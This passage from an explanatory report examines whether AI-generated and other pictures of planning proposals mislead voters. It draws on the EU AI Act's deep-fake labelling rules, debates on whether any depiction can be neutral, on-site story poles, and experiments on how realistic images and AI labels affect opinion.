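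Besides faces and voices, the Act's definition of deep fakes includes images that resemble existing objects and places. In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) counts buildings as objects and interprets "existing" to include things that "can plausibly exist", so a picture of a new district on an empty field could count as a deep fake. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Labelling requirements under the AI Act* noted that under a narrow interpretation, an AI image of an invented World Cup celebration in an invented place would probably need no label.

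An image is a deep fake only if it would also falsely appear "authentic or truthful", and it is unclear whether the town's picture would. Residents know that nobody has built the car-free square, so they are unlikely to mistake the picture for a photograph of it. The Commission considers what the audience expects, and photorealism alone doesn't decide the matter. But truthfulness includes factual correctness, and an image can be a deep fake even if nobody meant to deceive. A picture with bigger trees than the council intends to plant is rather similar to one of the Commission's examples of a deep fake, an advertising image that makes a product look better than the real one.

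Article 50 covers images of places, but the guidelines give no example of a proposed street or building. Whether a picture of a proposal needs a visible label depends on its context and on how well it matches the plan. The simplest course for a council is to label every AI picture.

The rules on hidden marks are clearer. Replacing the square's cars with trees would normally require a mark, because it changes the meaning of the photograph. Minor adjustments to colour or brightness would not, and neither would an ordinary rendered frame. The Commission also says that changing the lighting or removing a passer-by may be too insignificant to make an image a deep fake, depending on the context. In a close vote, however, slightly warmer light on one proposal could be enough to tilt the vote.

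Both duties are in force as of December 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, with a grace period until 2 December for adding hidden marks to the output of systems already on the market. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) confirmed on 2 December that this period had ended. Deployers don't have to label images from before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

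Personal, non-professional use is also exempt. If the town were in the EU, the planning office might have to label its picture of the car-free square, while a resident could post an unlabelled AI picture of the parking proposal on its worst day. The provider would still have to put a hidden mark in the resident's picture, but other residents would find it only if they checked for it.

### When a picture follows the rules and still misleads

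Suppose the planning office meets every requirement. It makes both pictures from the same photograph, taken at eye level at noon on a dry day in May. The trees are as tall as they will be when the nursery delivers them, and the captions disclose the use of AI. But noon in May suits a square with benches better than it suits a car park, whose main advantage is that shoppers can park near the door on a wet November evening. Each picture is accurate and the office has treated the options equally, yet the pair may still sway the vote toward the square. Adding pictures of a November evening would help, but the office can't show every hour of the year, so someone has to decide which hours are typical.

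Accuracy doesn't guarantee the right response either. Downes and Lange cite an argument by Daniel and Meitner that people may perceive an accurately projected landscape differently from the real one. Researchers also haven't settled how accurate a picture needs to be. Drawing a kerb ten centimetres out of place could matter a lot to someone who has to get a wheelchair past a parked car, even if it may not matter to someone else choosing between the two proposals.

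An official standard could even make a misleading picture more persuasive, if residents take compliance as proof that the picture is fair. Downes and Lange also worry that guidelines would make all visualisations look much the same. They imagine designers producing one kind that follows the guidelines and a freer kind that conveys atmosphere. If the town displayed both kinds, an option shown in an atmospheric picture might win more votes than one shown in a careful picture.

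Supporters of rules can concede much of this and reply that rules at least make a picture checkable. Today, if a shopkeeper complains that the trees are too tall, the office can say the picture is only an impression. Under a rule that trees must be drawn at the height they will have when delivered, the shopkeeper can measure them against the church door in the picture and ask the office to redraw them. With the original photograph and a list of changes, an opponent can spot the missing bus stop or make a November version from the same viewpoint. Downes and Lange add that a documented procedure protects designers from clients who want a prettier picture and from blame if the design later changes.

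This reply is more convincing for accuracy than for tilt. A surveyor can find a misplaced kerb, but nobody can tell from looking at the two pictures how many votes an option gains from being shown at noon in May. Estimating that requires a measure of balance for the whole set of pictures. Even checking accuracy takes time, skill and access to the survey data, and the planning office has more of all three than most residents do.

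Strict rules could also exclude the cheap AI pictures that let residents without money show their own ideas. The council could apply looser rules before options reach the ballot, then pay to have every option on it drawn to the same standard. Sheppard similarly tried to match the required accuracy to the stage of a project.

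## The case that no depiction is neutral

Some people would distrust the pictures even if the council paid one studio to draw every option to the same standard, because they think no picture can be neutral. They would rather residents saw pictures made by several sides, or depictions that show much less, than one official set that looks fair.

### The argument step by step

1. Any picture of the square shows it from some viewpoint, at some moment, and with some people and vehicles in it or none.
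2. The facts about a proposal don't settle these details.
3. Each of these details can affect what residents think of the proposal.
4. Whoever makes the picture therefore chooses, knowingly or not, between pictures that would lead to different votes.
5. So a single official picture always favours one option.

In *Peering through the smoke?*, MacFarlane, Stagg and colleagues (2005) describe these decisions from experience, since all four worked with landscape visualisations. Someone who builds a landscape on a computer decides how finely to model the ground, whether to exaggerate its height, which seasonal colours and weather to show, and where to place people, animals and vehicles. Two of their images show the countryside near Hadrian's Wall in northern England from the same viewpoint. One uses coarse data, while the other uses finer data and adds individual trees, which makes it look much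 more like a real place.

Someone also had to choose which futures to draw. The images covered an area where the authorities had culled the livestock of 25 neighbouring farms during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. Stagg based the scenarios on the national park authority's recovery plan and on informal suggestions from its staff. A farmer who wanted to restock might have asked for different scenarios.

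MacFarlane and colleagues want the people who make such images to examine how their own values lead them to prefer some outcomes, a habit that social scientists call positionality. They also point out that wind farm developers often commission the pictures of their own projects for environmental statements.

### Does each step hold?

The first step is true of still pictures but less so of explorable scenes. MacFarlane and colleagues mention an experiment at Teesside in which people placed wind turbines in a computer landscape, chose their size and moved around to look at them. The viewers chose the viewpoint, but somebody else had chosen the light. Leaving out all the people doesn't make a picture neutral either, because an empty square can look lifeless.

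The second step is only partly right, because the facts rule out many pictures but don't leave just one. The nursery can say how tall the trees will be, and weather records show how often it rains. If it rains on one day in three, the office could show rain in one picture out of three. But that doesn't work for a single picture, and someone could still object that wet days matter less because fewer people are out.

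Experiments can test how much these details affect people. In *More Art Than Science*, Lewis (2012) wrote that the preparer's judgement and the planning setting affect how a visualisation looks, which may influence how people evaluate a plan. He also found comparatively little research on how planners use visualisations in practice. A change of view may matter little when one option is clearly the best, as in the tower-siting experiment.

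The argument's last step goes too far, because the effects of different details can cancel out. Sunshine in one picture may favor the car-free square, while a high viewpoint in the other makes the cars look small and so favors the option that has them. An official pair of pictures could by luck produce the same vote as a fairer pair, although nobody could tell from the pictures.

Even if every picture favours some option, an official picture may still be much fairer than an advocate's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when the office can draw the proposals however it likes, between 40 and 60 residents in 100 choose the car-free square, depending on the pictures. Rules about tree height, eye level and matching weather might narrow that range to between 47 and 53. The permitted pictures still wouldn't be neutral, but the choice between them could decide the vote only if the town were almost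 evenly divided.

One advantage of an advocate's picture is that residents know who made it. Someone who sees the shopkeepers' logo under a sunny car park can allow for the shopkeepers' bias. Residents may examine an official picture less closely, so a small bias in it could change more votes than a large one in a campaign leaflet. This is a good reason to distrust a single official picture, but its strength depends on how much people really discount advocates' pictures.

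MacFarlane and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion than the fifth step does. They think visualisations can rarely if ever be value neutral, but they want people to keep using them and to be as open as possible about how the images were made. They add that they aren't accusing anyone of bias or error. For the town, this would mean publishing the reasons for choosing noon in May along with the picture. A resident who disagreed could then dispute those reasons.

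### One picture, different viewers

Viewers also differ, so a time of day that seems neutral to one resident may not seem neutral to another. In one of the Montréal studies in *The urban right to AI*, 12 people, both residents and newcomers, judged 60 views of 20 streets. In another, 28 residents rated and ranked street images and discussed them in small groups. Across the studies, people agreed more about some visible qualities than about social ones such as inclusivity. A picture of the town's square at dusk might look inviting to one resident and unsafe to another.

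These samples are small, though, and disagreement among viewers doesn't by itself show that a picture favors one option. Two people can learn the same things from an accurate picture and still want different squares. The greater agreement about visible qualities is also mildly encouraging for supporters of realistic depictions, since it suggests that people take some of the same information from an image. The dissertation concludes that cities should record the remaining disagreement instead of treating it as noise in the data. A council that did this would have a reason to show the square at more than one time of day.

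### Letting each side show its own pictures

If every picture favours someone, one remedy is to let both sides make pictures. Supporters of the car-free square could show their picture of it on a June afternoon, the shopkeepers could show it on a wet November evening, and each side could point out what the other had left out.

The German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, sees competing pictures more as a problem to solve. Its *Dialog-Werkzeug* (2021), a short guide for municipalities, deals with towns where very different images of the same planned turbines circulate online. It cites a Marburg newspaper headline that a new visualisation of a wind project "gives a different picture". The agency accepts much of the argument against neutrality, noting that turbines look different depending on the weather, the time of day and the viewpoint, and that a still picture can't show them turning.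 But it says good photomontages can move towards objective reality.

It advises the municipality to commission the images itself, or at least oversee the work, rather than leave this to the developer alone. Before anyone makes an image, the municipality can agree on five to ten viewpoints with people from the affected districts or with groups that oppose the project. The specialists should show different times of day or levels of cloud cover. They should also log each camera position, date, hour, focal length and editing program so that others can check or reproduce the images.

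Showing rival pictures side by side may not be enough. Horelt, who works at the firm that drew up the agency's guide, says that each party to a wind-farm conflict uses images to support its position, and that outsiders struggle to tell serious images from manipulative ones. Horelt wants local politicians, officials and journalists to learn "Bildkritik", or image criticism, much as journalists learn to question their sources.

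A dispute in San Francisco shows what can happen when nobody sets terms for how options are depicted. Pho (2026) reports in *People can’t stop AI-generating visions of San Francisco* that people arguing about whether the city should allow much more housing now trade AI pictures on social media. Some pictures promote denser neighbourhoods and others mock the idea. The pictures show, for example, the Marina district as Miami or a giant apartment complex beside Golden Gate Park. The architect Mark Hogan told Pho that most of the images don't reflect what is financially or structurally feasible.

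This is weak evidence against showing rival pictures at a town meeting, because the people posting weren't depicting fixed proposals before a vote, and many of them only wanted to provoke. The town could require both sides to depict the same two written proposals. Still, the San Francisco example shows that pictures from both sides aren't enough for an informative comparison.

The sides may also have unequal resources. A developer can pay for a film of a walk through the finished street, while the neighbours have only a free image model and a few hours. In 2005, MacFarlane and colleagues described three ways to involve people: asking for their ideas before making the images, showing the images to more of them, and giving them the tools. They concluded that truly participatory visualisation was not yet available. Image models have since given the neighbours the tools, but they would still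 need the council to publish the survey data.

Money also doesn't help an option that has no sponsor. Nobody may draw the weekend closure or the square as it is now, so a contest between the two loudest groups could make people forget both options. The council would have to provide those pictures itself and would then need some rules after all.

Rival exaggerations need not cancel out. If one side's picture gains it twelve votes in 100 and the other side's wins back only four, the first side still has a net gain of eight. Both sides may even exaggerate the same thing. Supporters of the car-free square could draw huge trees because they give shade, while shopkeepers could draw them because they hide the shop signs. A resident who compared the two pictures would find that they agreed, and so would overestimate the size of the trees.

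People who favour using rival pictures can reply that each side has a strong motive to find the other's mistakes, such as a missing bus stop. A side would look for an omission that hurts it, but would have little reason to question the trees, which suit both sides. The log that the German agency recommends would help, because any resident could use it to check both pictures.

### Showing less

The other remedy is to show less. A line drawing can leave out the weather. A massing model, which represents buildings as plain blocks, shows how large they will be but not what they are made of. Some places go further and have the applicant mark a building's outline on the site at full size.

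Kanton Zürich's *Planungs- und Baugesetz (PBG)* (1975), the Swiss canton's planning and building law, requires applicants to mark out their projects on site wherever this is possible, except for boundary changes. The markers must be in place before the authority announces the project and stay up for at least the 20 days when the public can inspect the plans. If the applicant removes them before the case is finally settled, the authority can order them to be put back in a dispute. Kanton Zug's *Kommentar zum Planungs- und Baugesetz (PBG) samt Verordnung (V PBG)* gives a more specific rule: the frame must show the future building's volume, including its outline, height and roof ridge line, and clearly mark the level of the ground floor.

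Californians call these markers story poles. Under Los Altos Hills' *Story Pole Policy*, which the council updated in September 2025, applicants must string orange fencing between the poles to trace the ridges and eaves at least ten days before a hearing. They also mark any trees they want to cut down. The City of Novato's *Story Poles* (2026) requires poles on sloping sites and scenic ridges. The applicant pays for them, and a surveyor or engineer must certify their positions and heights.

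The first step of the argument applies less to poles than to any picture, because nobody working for the applicant chooses the viewpoint or the moment. Neighbours see the poles from their own kitchens, in any weather, with the usual people and cars in the street.

Poles would need some adapting for the town's square, where most changes are at ground level. Los Altos Hills has applicants mark pools and driveways with ribbon. The town could tape out the forty parking spaces for a week, then put up twelve poles as tall as the trees will be on delivery. Residents would see how much room each proposal takes up but learn little about the shade or the paving.

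Even so, showing only a building's bulk can also bias a decision. In San José Spotlight's *Los Gatos eases pole requirement for developments*, Rob Rennie, a councillor in the Californian town of Los Gatos, complains that opponents of a development use the poles to generate "a bunch of angst" about its size. Orange netting is easy to see from a distance, but it can't show the homes inside the building or who might live there. Rennie, who voted to relax the rule, was giving his opinion of opponents' motives and did not measure the poles' effect.

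Ali Miano, a resident of the same town, said that poles alert her when a building is going to block the view of the mountains. If it really would, her opposition comes from learning a fact rather than from being biased by the poles. But the poles show neighbours what they would lose, while neighbours have to read about what others would gain.

Poles are also expensive on large sites. A developer planning a 15-acre project told San José Spotlight that they were a burden in cost, time and logistics. California's housing department told Los Gatos that the town's pole policy "poses a constraint to the construction of new housing", according to The Real Deal's *Los Gatos relaxes story pole rules for new developments* (2024). The council voted 3–2 to ease the policy. Developments with enough affordable homes can now use digital renderings instead of poles, other multi-family projects can choose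 between the two, and any building over 55 feet tall must have a rendering.

The usual answer to these objections is to combine poles with pictures. Zurich's authorities can also ask for photomontages or models when the project or site justifies it. Miano, too, supported the change in Los Gatos, as long as the public could see some rendering. Adding pictures gives residents more information, but it also brings back choices about weather and viewpoint that poles don't require.

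Line drawings have a similar weakness, because using the same plain style for both proposals could tilt the vote towards parking even though it treats them equally. The parking proposal loses little as a line drawing, since a shopper mainly wants to know how many spaces there will be and how close they are to the door. A drawing of the car-free square leaves out the shade and the colour of the stone, which are part of why people want it.

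### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement depends on how much pictures change opinion. If changing the weather in a picture sways one vote in 100, the council can reasonably use realistic pictures and worry about fairness only in very close votes. If it sways ten, the cost of a surveyor, a second set of pictures or a row of poles is easier to justify.

It is also unclear whether discussion corrects the effect. Letting each side bring its own pictures works best if residents notice exaggerations and point them out to one another. In the Montréal studies, structured discussion brought people closer together on some criteria but didn't end their disagreements. But people can come to agree on something wrong. For instance, one person at the table may praise the large trees in a picture, and the others may start to count on them.

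Supporters of rules also need a way to measure how much depictions tilt a vote. They can compare the votes that two sets of pictures produce, which doesn't require a neutral vote as a baseline. People who deny that any depiction is neutral can object that no such baseline exists, and that is a fair objection to calling one picture "unbiased".

It also matters whether an AI can be trained to avoid tilt. If an image model tends to add sunshine and cheerful crowds, opponents who use the same model may get them too, and their pictures will be a poorer check on the official ones. But training needs a clear target, and residents may not supply one. In a Montréal workshop that compared images from two models, 1,100 of 2,100 judgements favoured neither.

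## How far pictures move individual opinion

Researchers have measured how much pictures change people's opinions when they answer surveys or make choices on their own, without debating first. In one well-known experiment, AI pictures of car-free streets raised support for a transport bill by one point on a ten-point scale. Most other experiments found smaller effects or none, and in one, realistic pictures seem to have put people off.

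### AI pictures of car-free American streets

In *AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies*, Dubey, Hardy and colleagues (2024) ran two online surveys of Americans. In Study 1, participants read about an invented bill to put more money into public transport, widen pavements, and build bus and bike lanes on major roads. The researchers made the wording ambitious and antagonistic to test whether pictures would help with divisive proposals.

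For each of the three measures, participants saw a photograph of a well-known street as it is now, such as the I-35 motorway in Austin, Texas, and then a screen showing what the measure would do to that street. The researchers had randomly assigned participants to groups. One group read a short description of the change, another saw a simple cartoon, and another saw a photorealistic picture that the researchers had made by inpainting with DALL-E 2, an image model from 2022. Participants then rated their support from 1 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support) and said whether they would sign a petition for the bill. The survey took about two minutes.

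| Study 1 | Text | Cartoon | AI picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average support, all 1,486 participants | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Average support, 257 Republicans | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Republicans willing to sign the petition | 17.6% | 16.7% | 32.5% |

The AI pictures raised support by 1.0 point over text, while the cartoons raised it by 0.6. The remaining 0.4 reflects photorealism and any other differences between the AI pictures and the cartoons. This 0.4-point gap is statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.036).

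The ratings can be roughly converted into votes by assuming that they follow a bell curve and that everyone whose rating is above the middle of the scale votes yes. The bill would then get about 49 votes in 100 with text, 57 with cartoons and 61 with AI pictures. These numbers are only approximate, since real ratings probably don't follow a bell curve, but they suggest that going from text to pictures could decide a close vote, and that going from cartoons to photorealistic pictures might move four or five votes in 100.

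Among Republicans, the cartoons didn't help, so the whole gain came from the AI pictures. The petition answers appear to show a large effect, but the groups were small. Of the 83 Republicans who saw AI pictures, 27 said they would sign, compared with 18 of 102 who read text and 12 of 72 who saw cartoons. If the AI pictures had made no difference, about 14 of the 83 would have agreed to sign, so the result depends on about 13 people. Democrats and Independents showed a similar pattern with smaller differences.

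For Study 2, Dubey and colleagues registered their plan in advance, recruited 1,600 people and made new pictures with another image model, Stable Diffusion. They found the same overall result. Republicans again showed a similar pattern, but not all of the differences were statistically significant.

This time the researchers asked how well the visuals had helped people imagine what the bill would do. The AI pictures scored 8.4 out of 10, the text 7.0 and the cartoons 6.6. People who saw the AI pictures also expected the bill to improve their lives more (6.0, compared with 5.2 for text and 5.4 for cartoons). Dubey and colleagues conclude that the pictures worked by helping people imagine the benefits. That is plausible, but people who already liked the bill may have rated everything higher. The conclusion also doesn't explain why cartoons beat text in Study 1, if cartoons are no better than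 text at helping people imagine the result.

### What the car-free pictures left out

Every "after" picture showed the result the bill's supporters wanted, and none showed drawbacks such as a commuter stuck in the one remaining car lane or a street dug up for two years. The experiment resembles a meeting where the supporters of the car-free square have brought a picture but the shopkeepers haven't, so it can't show what would happen if both sides had pictures of equal quality.

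The comparison also favored the future, because the researchers showed the present in ordinary street photographs and the future in pictures they had made to look appealing. They took their DALL-E 2 prompts from Better Streets AI, a project that makes images of car-free versions of American streets. They didn't tell participants that AI had made the pictures.

Even the 0.4 points between cartoons and AI pictures may not all be due to photorealism. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that their images differed in many ways, including colour and how much they stood out, although a check found the cartoons and AI pictures about equally colourful. In *Visualizing greener cities*, a commentary on the study, Metze and Rojas-Padilla (2024) ask whether the pictures' colours, composition, people or story could explain their success, and whether it matters who makes and spreads them. The experiment does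 not answer these questions. A good drawing of a crowd of happy pedestrians, for example, may persuade people just as well as a photorealistic picture of the same scene.

Some of the gain may have come from participants learning what the bill would do rather than from the pictures biasing them, but the bill was hypothetical, so nobody could check whether it would produce the streets shown. Participants also answered right after seeing the pictures, whereas the town's residents might have weeks to think before they vote.

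Pictures from today's image models would look more like photographs than DALL-E 2's did, but experiments with other subjects suggest that they wouldn't necessarily be more persuasive.

### Disaster pictures that people resisted

Supporters of the car-free square could also try to frighten people, for instance with a picture of the square in ten years if cars stay, jammed with traffic and grey with exhaust. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments on pictures of this general kind, with 2,580 Americans. Participants read a call for climate action, with or without an AI picture of a disaster, then rated how willing they were to make personal sacrifices for the climate on a seven-point scale.

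Study 1 used pictures of flooded cities. Willingness averaged 4.2 with text alone, 4.6 with a schematic picture and 4.5 with a realistic one. After adjustment for things like age and political views, neither picture had a significant effect compared with text alone, though the schematic one came close (p = 0.059). In Study 2, which added wildfires and hurricanes, the type of picture made no significant difference.

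Bünzli and Eppler explain this by two reactions that cancel out. The realistic pictures made people more afraid, sad and guilty, and people who felt these emotions more strongly were more willing to make sacrifices. But the pictures also made people feel that someone was trying to pressure them. This leads to what psychologists call reactance, a mixture of anger and counter-argument, and people who felt it were less willing to make sacrifices. In Study 1, the realistic pictures clearly increased the feeling of pressure, while the schematic ones hardly did. In Study 2, both kinds increased it, but the realistic ones did so more. The experiments show that the pictures caused both reactions. They are weaker evidence that those reactions changed people's willingness, because the researchers couldn't assign people to feel guilty or angry.

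Study 3 used the realistic pictures from Study 2 and asked people where they thought the picture came from.

| What participants saw | Average willingness (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 4.8 |
| Picture they took for a photograph | 4.9 |
| Picture they thought was AI-made, or weren't sure about | 4.3 |
| Picture with a label saying AI had created it | 4.6 |

People who suspected AI were significantly less willing than those who saw only text. But the researchers randomly assigned the picture and the label, not the suspicion. People who dislike climate campaigns may be quicker to call a campaign's picture fake, and they would have given low ratings anyway.

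A rough comparison of the averages avoids this problem. Only 148 people who saw the unlabelled picture took it for a photograph. If a third of the sample saw that version, average willingness among everyone who saw it was about 4.5, or 0.3 below text alone. So the picture probably lowered willingness in this study, regardless of who was suspicious. But the same pictures had no significant effect in Study 2, so the result isn't settled.

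These pictures also had a dramatic, stylised look that newer image models can avoid. Fewer people might suspect AI if the picture were more convincing, but even those who thought the disaster picture was a photograph were hardly more willing than those who saw only text.

### When words do as well as pictures

A picture can seem powerful simply because it was compared with a very short text. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a study of attitudes to foreign policy, separates the effect of images from the effect of text length. The paper first appeared in July 2026 as *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations*. It compared an AI-made video, a long text with AI images, a long text without images and a short summary.

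The researchers couldn't distinguish the video's effects from those of the plain long text, and the video did marginally worse than the text with images. They had expected it to stir the strongest feelings and change the most minds. All three longer versions had more effect than the short summary on everything except attention.

This matters for the car-free streets study because Dubey and colleagues gave their text group only a brief description of each result. A few paragraphs about a child cycling to school along the former car lane might have narrowed the gap. In the town, a vivid page of text about the weekend closure could likewise partly make up for the lack of a picture.

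Pictures also don't reliably make false stories more believable than text does. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans disinformation about the missing airliner MH370 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, using text, AI-made stills or real video taken out of context. The AI images rarely did better than text or video. The real video was more credible than text, but only for Ukraine. Believing a news story is different from preferring a design for a square, and a plane's disappearance is easier to describe in a few sentences than a place is.

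### A nature park with a picture of every option

The closest match to the town's vote comes from a nature park in Israel. Hadar Ben-Asher (2021), in *Visualization models as predictive, data-based tools for assessing future ecological landscapes*, asked 176 people to act as the park's manager. About two-thirds were professionals such as ecologists, foresters and landscape architects, and the rest were members of the public. They made five choices between two ways of managing the land, such as whether to thin the pines or leave them alone, and could see both options.

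Everyone received the same scientific information in short summaries, graphs and maps. About half also saw renderings of the park in 30 years' time under each option, from three viewpoints. The renderings came from a 3D model based on three decades of ecological data, not from an AI image generator. Forty professionals had tested how well the 3D model showed the present landscape. Given a rendering and eight photographs, they included the matching photograph among their three closest choices 83% of the time, compared with 37.5% expected by chance.

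Hadar Ben-Asher expected the renderings to make people more willing to intervene in nature, but on average they didn't. People with renderings chose the more interventionist option 54% of the time and people without them 59%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

But the renderings did matter for two choices, even though the average doesn't show it. People who saw them were significantly less likely to favour thinning the pines over leaving them alone, and less likely to favour treating patches of forest after a fire. The second result surprised Hadar Ben-Asher, because the renderings showed the untreated forest as dense and partly dried out. Most people in both groups still chose to treat it. These results suggest that pictures don't always help the side proposing a change.

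The renderings had a clearer effect on confidence. People who saw them were 78% sure of their choices on average, compared with 74% for those who did not (p = 0.024). Almost all of that gain came from people with a planning background, whose confidence rose from 69% to 80%. Scientists stayed at 79%, and the public's confidence barely changed. When Hadar Ben-Asher grouped people by employer instead of profession, the overall gain was no longer significant, and confidence among Nature and Parks Authority staff fell from 83% to 73%.

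The questions had no right answers, so it is unclear whether the planners had become better at choosing or only more confident. Ten comments described the experiment as misleading or as steering people towards a result, and eight of those came from people who had seen the renderings. Some people evidently noticed that even a picture based on 30 years of data could influence them.

### Sketches and finished images

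Designers have long argued over whether to show the public rough sketches or polished images. *Effect of Visual Quality and Animation of Concept Representations on Users’ Responses* (Ozcelik Buskermolen, Terken and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a proposed hospital room whose lights and sounds would adapt to events such as a doctor's visit. The 48 participants had all spent a night in hospital in the past five years. They all read the same description, then saw the room in either pen-and-paper sketches or computer renderings, shown as stills or as a simple animation.

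Neither the polished images nor animation made the room significantly more appealing. Its rating averaged 5.8 out of 7 across all the versions. But with only 24 people in each group, the researchers would probably have missed an effect smaller than about half a point.

The style of image did affect how people examined the idea. Those who saw polished images were more convinced that the room would work in real life as shown than those who saw sketches (5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.8). In the interviews, people who saw sketches raised more doubts about whether they would really like the room (an average of 1.4 remarks each, compared with 0.6). They also gave more opinions with reasons (3.8 compared with 2.5) and fewer without (1.3 compared with 3.1), and drew more on their own time in hospital.

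A photorealistic picture of the car-free square might work the same way. Residents who see it might like the proposal no more than if they had seen a sketch, but ask fewer questions about who will water the trees or where the delivery vans will stop. A survey that measured only support would not detect this difference, but the group could make a different choice because it raised fewer doubts.

When people judge only the images, they prefer tidy ones, but not necessarily the most computer-like. Macomber and Yang (2011), in *The Role of Sketch Finish and Style in User Responses*, collected 584 online rankings of drawings of a cube, a chair and a mobile phone. Each participant saw one object in four styles and ranked them from 1 (liked least) to 4 (liked most). Rough sketches always came last. Among the shaded drawings, a clean hand sketch always came first, ahead of a model made with design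 software. For the phone, the hand sketch averaged 3.47, while the computer model averaged 2.11, only slightly above the rough sketch at 2.02. The computer model took two hours to make, compared with seven minutes for the hand sketch.

Macomber and Yang deliberately left the question vague, and nobody said whether they would want the phone or the chair, so the rankings can't show that a neater drawing wins votes for a proposal. They do suggest that people can dislike a sketch for being messy without needing it to look like a photograph. Clean line drawings of both of the town's options might therefore avoid that dislike.

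### Realistic pictures and belief

Photorealism may affect what people believe more than what they want. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025), Guo, Zhong and Hu showed 212 Americans 20 false headlines with AI-made images and 20 true ones with real photographs. Participants rated how realistic each image looked and how much evidence it gave for its headline, then how much they believed the headline. They believed false headlines more when they rated the image as more realistic or as stronger evidence.

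This is a correlation, because Guo and colleagues didn't pair the same headline with more and less realistic versions of one image. They wrote the false headlines to fit existing AI images, so a strange scene may have made the image look less realistic and the headline less believable. Someone inclined to believe a story may also have rated its image as more realistic.

Their results on corrections are more encouraging. After participants learned which headlines were false, average belief in those headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, and it fell about as much when the images were realistic as when they weren't. Looking carefully at the pictures may also have helped a little, since 150 other people who hadn't rated the images first believed the false headlines slightly more (4.41 versus 4.14).

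Guo and colleagues told people that a whole headline was false, which is easier to act on than learning that one detail of a picture is wrong. In the town, a correction might tell residents that the trees in the picture are forty years old and that the nursery will deliver saplings. Residents would still have to imagine the square without all that shade.

### Whether an AI label removes the effect

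The labels that European and British rules call for give less information than such a correction, because viewers learn from them how the picture was made but not what is wrong with it. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that these labels often reduce people's trust in the material without making it much less persuasive.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, most clearly separated an article's perceived accuracy from readers' support for the policy it describes. They gave a random sample of 3,861 British adults an illustrated article about a universal basic income. For half of them, a line at the end said that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced people's interest in the policy. Support for the policy fell by 0.02 points,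 a difference well within chance.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found much the same for short texts about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved the views of 1,601 Americans by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The effect did not differ significantly between people told that the writer was an AI, people told it was a human policy expert, and people told nothing about the writer. The label described the AI as an expert, which may have reduced any loss of trust.

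Both experiments depended mainly on words, and an argument can be convincing whoever wrote it. A picture has no argument to check, so a label could matter more. In two experiments with misleading AI images, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This effect was modest, and the effect on willingness to share the images was weaker. Some of the labels warned that the content could mislead, rather than only saying that AI made it. For video, *From AI labels to trust* found that a label made the content seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust or willingness to share it.

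Even a clear warning that a depiction is AI-generated may not stop it from influencing people. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments in which people watched a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence. The video still influenced participants who had first read a warning that it was a deepfake. Residents could similarly know that an AI made an image of a sunny square and still picture that square when they vote.

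In *Seeing Is Believing?*, by contrast, Verdi, Moeini-Jazani and Schwarz (2025) found across four studies that disclosing the use of AI in environmental appeals lowered both people's sense of climate risk and their support for the cause. In Bünzli and Eppler's Study 3, the label reduced trust in the sender. People who saw the labelled picture were also somewhat less willing to make sacrifices than those who saw only text, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). By the rough estimate above, however, they were about as willing as people who saw the same picture without a label. The label itself therefore doesn't seem to have reduced willingness much, perhaps because most people already suspected that AI made the picture.

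People often misjudge whether a news image is AI-made. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either an agency photograph or a closely matched AI version. When the real photograph had no credit, 47% of those who saw it said it was AI-made, compared with 46% for the unlabelled AI image. Naming the photographer reduced the share for the real photograph only to 43%.

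Adena and colleagues also offered readers the outlet's newsletter. Neither the AI image nor its label had a significant effect on sign-ups. Of the readers shown the uncredited photograph, 36.5% signed up, compared with 37.0% to 39.3% of those shown the other versions. People who believed the image was AI-made were about ten percentage points less likely to sign up, even when it was a real photograph. But as with the disaster pictures, the researchers did not assign those beliefs at random. They also asked about the image after offering the newsletter, so people who disliked the outlet may have been more likely to say that it used AI.

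A label on the town's picture would probably make some residents trust the planning office less, without removing much of the advantage the car-free square gets from being shown in sunshine. If the office labels its picture and a campaign group doesn't, the label could itself bias opinion, since only the office would lose trust. None of these experiments tested labels on rival pictures, or a caption listing the details that the artist or the model invented.

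### What could explain the differences

The most direct evidence, from two experiments, suggests that much of the apparent power of realistic pictures comes from comparing them with alternatives that convey very little. Dubey and colleagues varied the comparison within one experiment, and the gain from AI pictures fell from 1.0 to 0.4 points when the alternative was a cartoon. The foreign-policy experiment varied the length of the text, and a long text could match a video. Neither experiment tested a long text about a place, and a place may be harder to describe in words than a foreign crisis.

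Another possible explanation is that the pictures of car-free streets offered people something pleasant, while the frightening pictures of disasters felt like pressure. Bünzli and Eppler favour this explanation and showed that their disaster pictures did make people feel pressured. But they didn't include a pleasant picture, so the contrast depends on comparing their study with that of Dubey and colleagues. The two studies also asked different questions, and backing a bill in a survey is easier than agreeing to make personal sacrifices. Nobody has tested the explanation properly by showing one group the square improved and another the square in decline, with the same proposal and the same question.

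Familiarity might matter too, because someone who already knows a place or a subject needs a picture less. Macomber and Yang suggested something similar after finding that people preferred a clean, realistic line drawing of the phone but a bold, stylised one of the chair. They thought people recognised the phone but had no fixed idea of how the unusual chair should look. However, they didn't ask whether people recognised either object, and a phone and a chair differ in many other ways.

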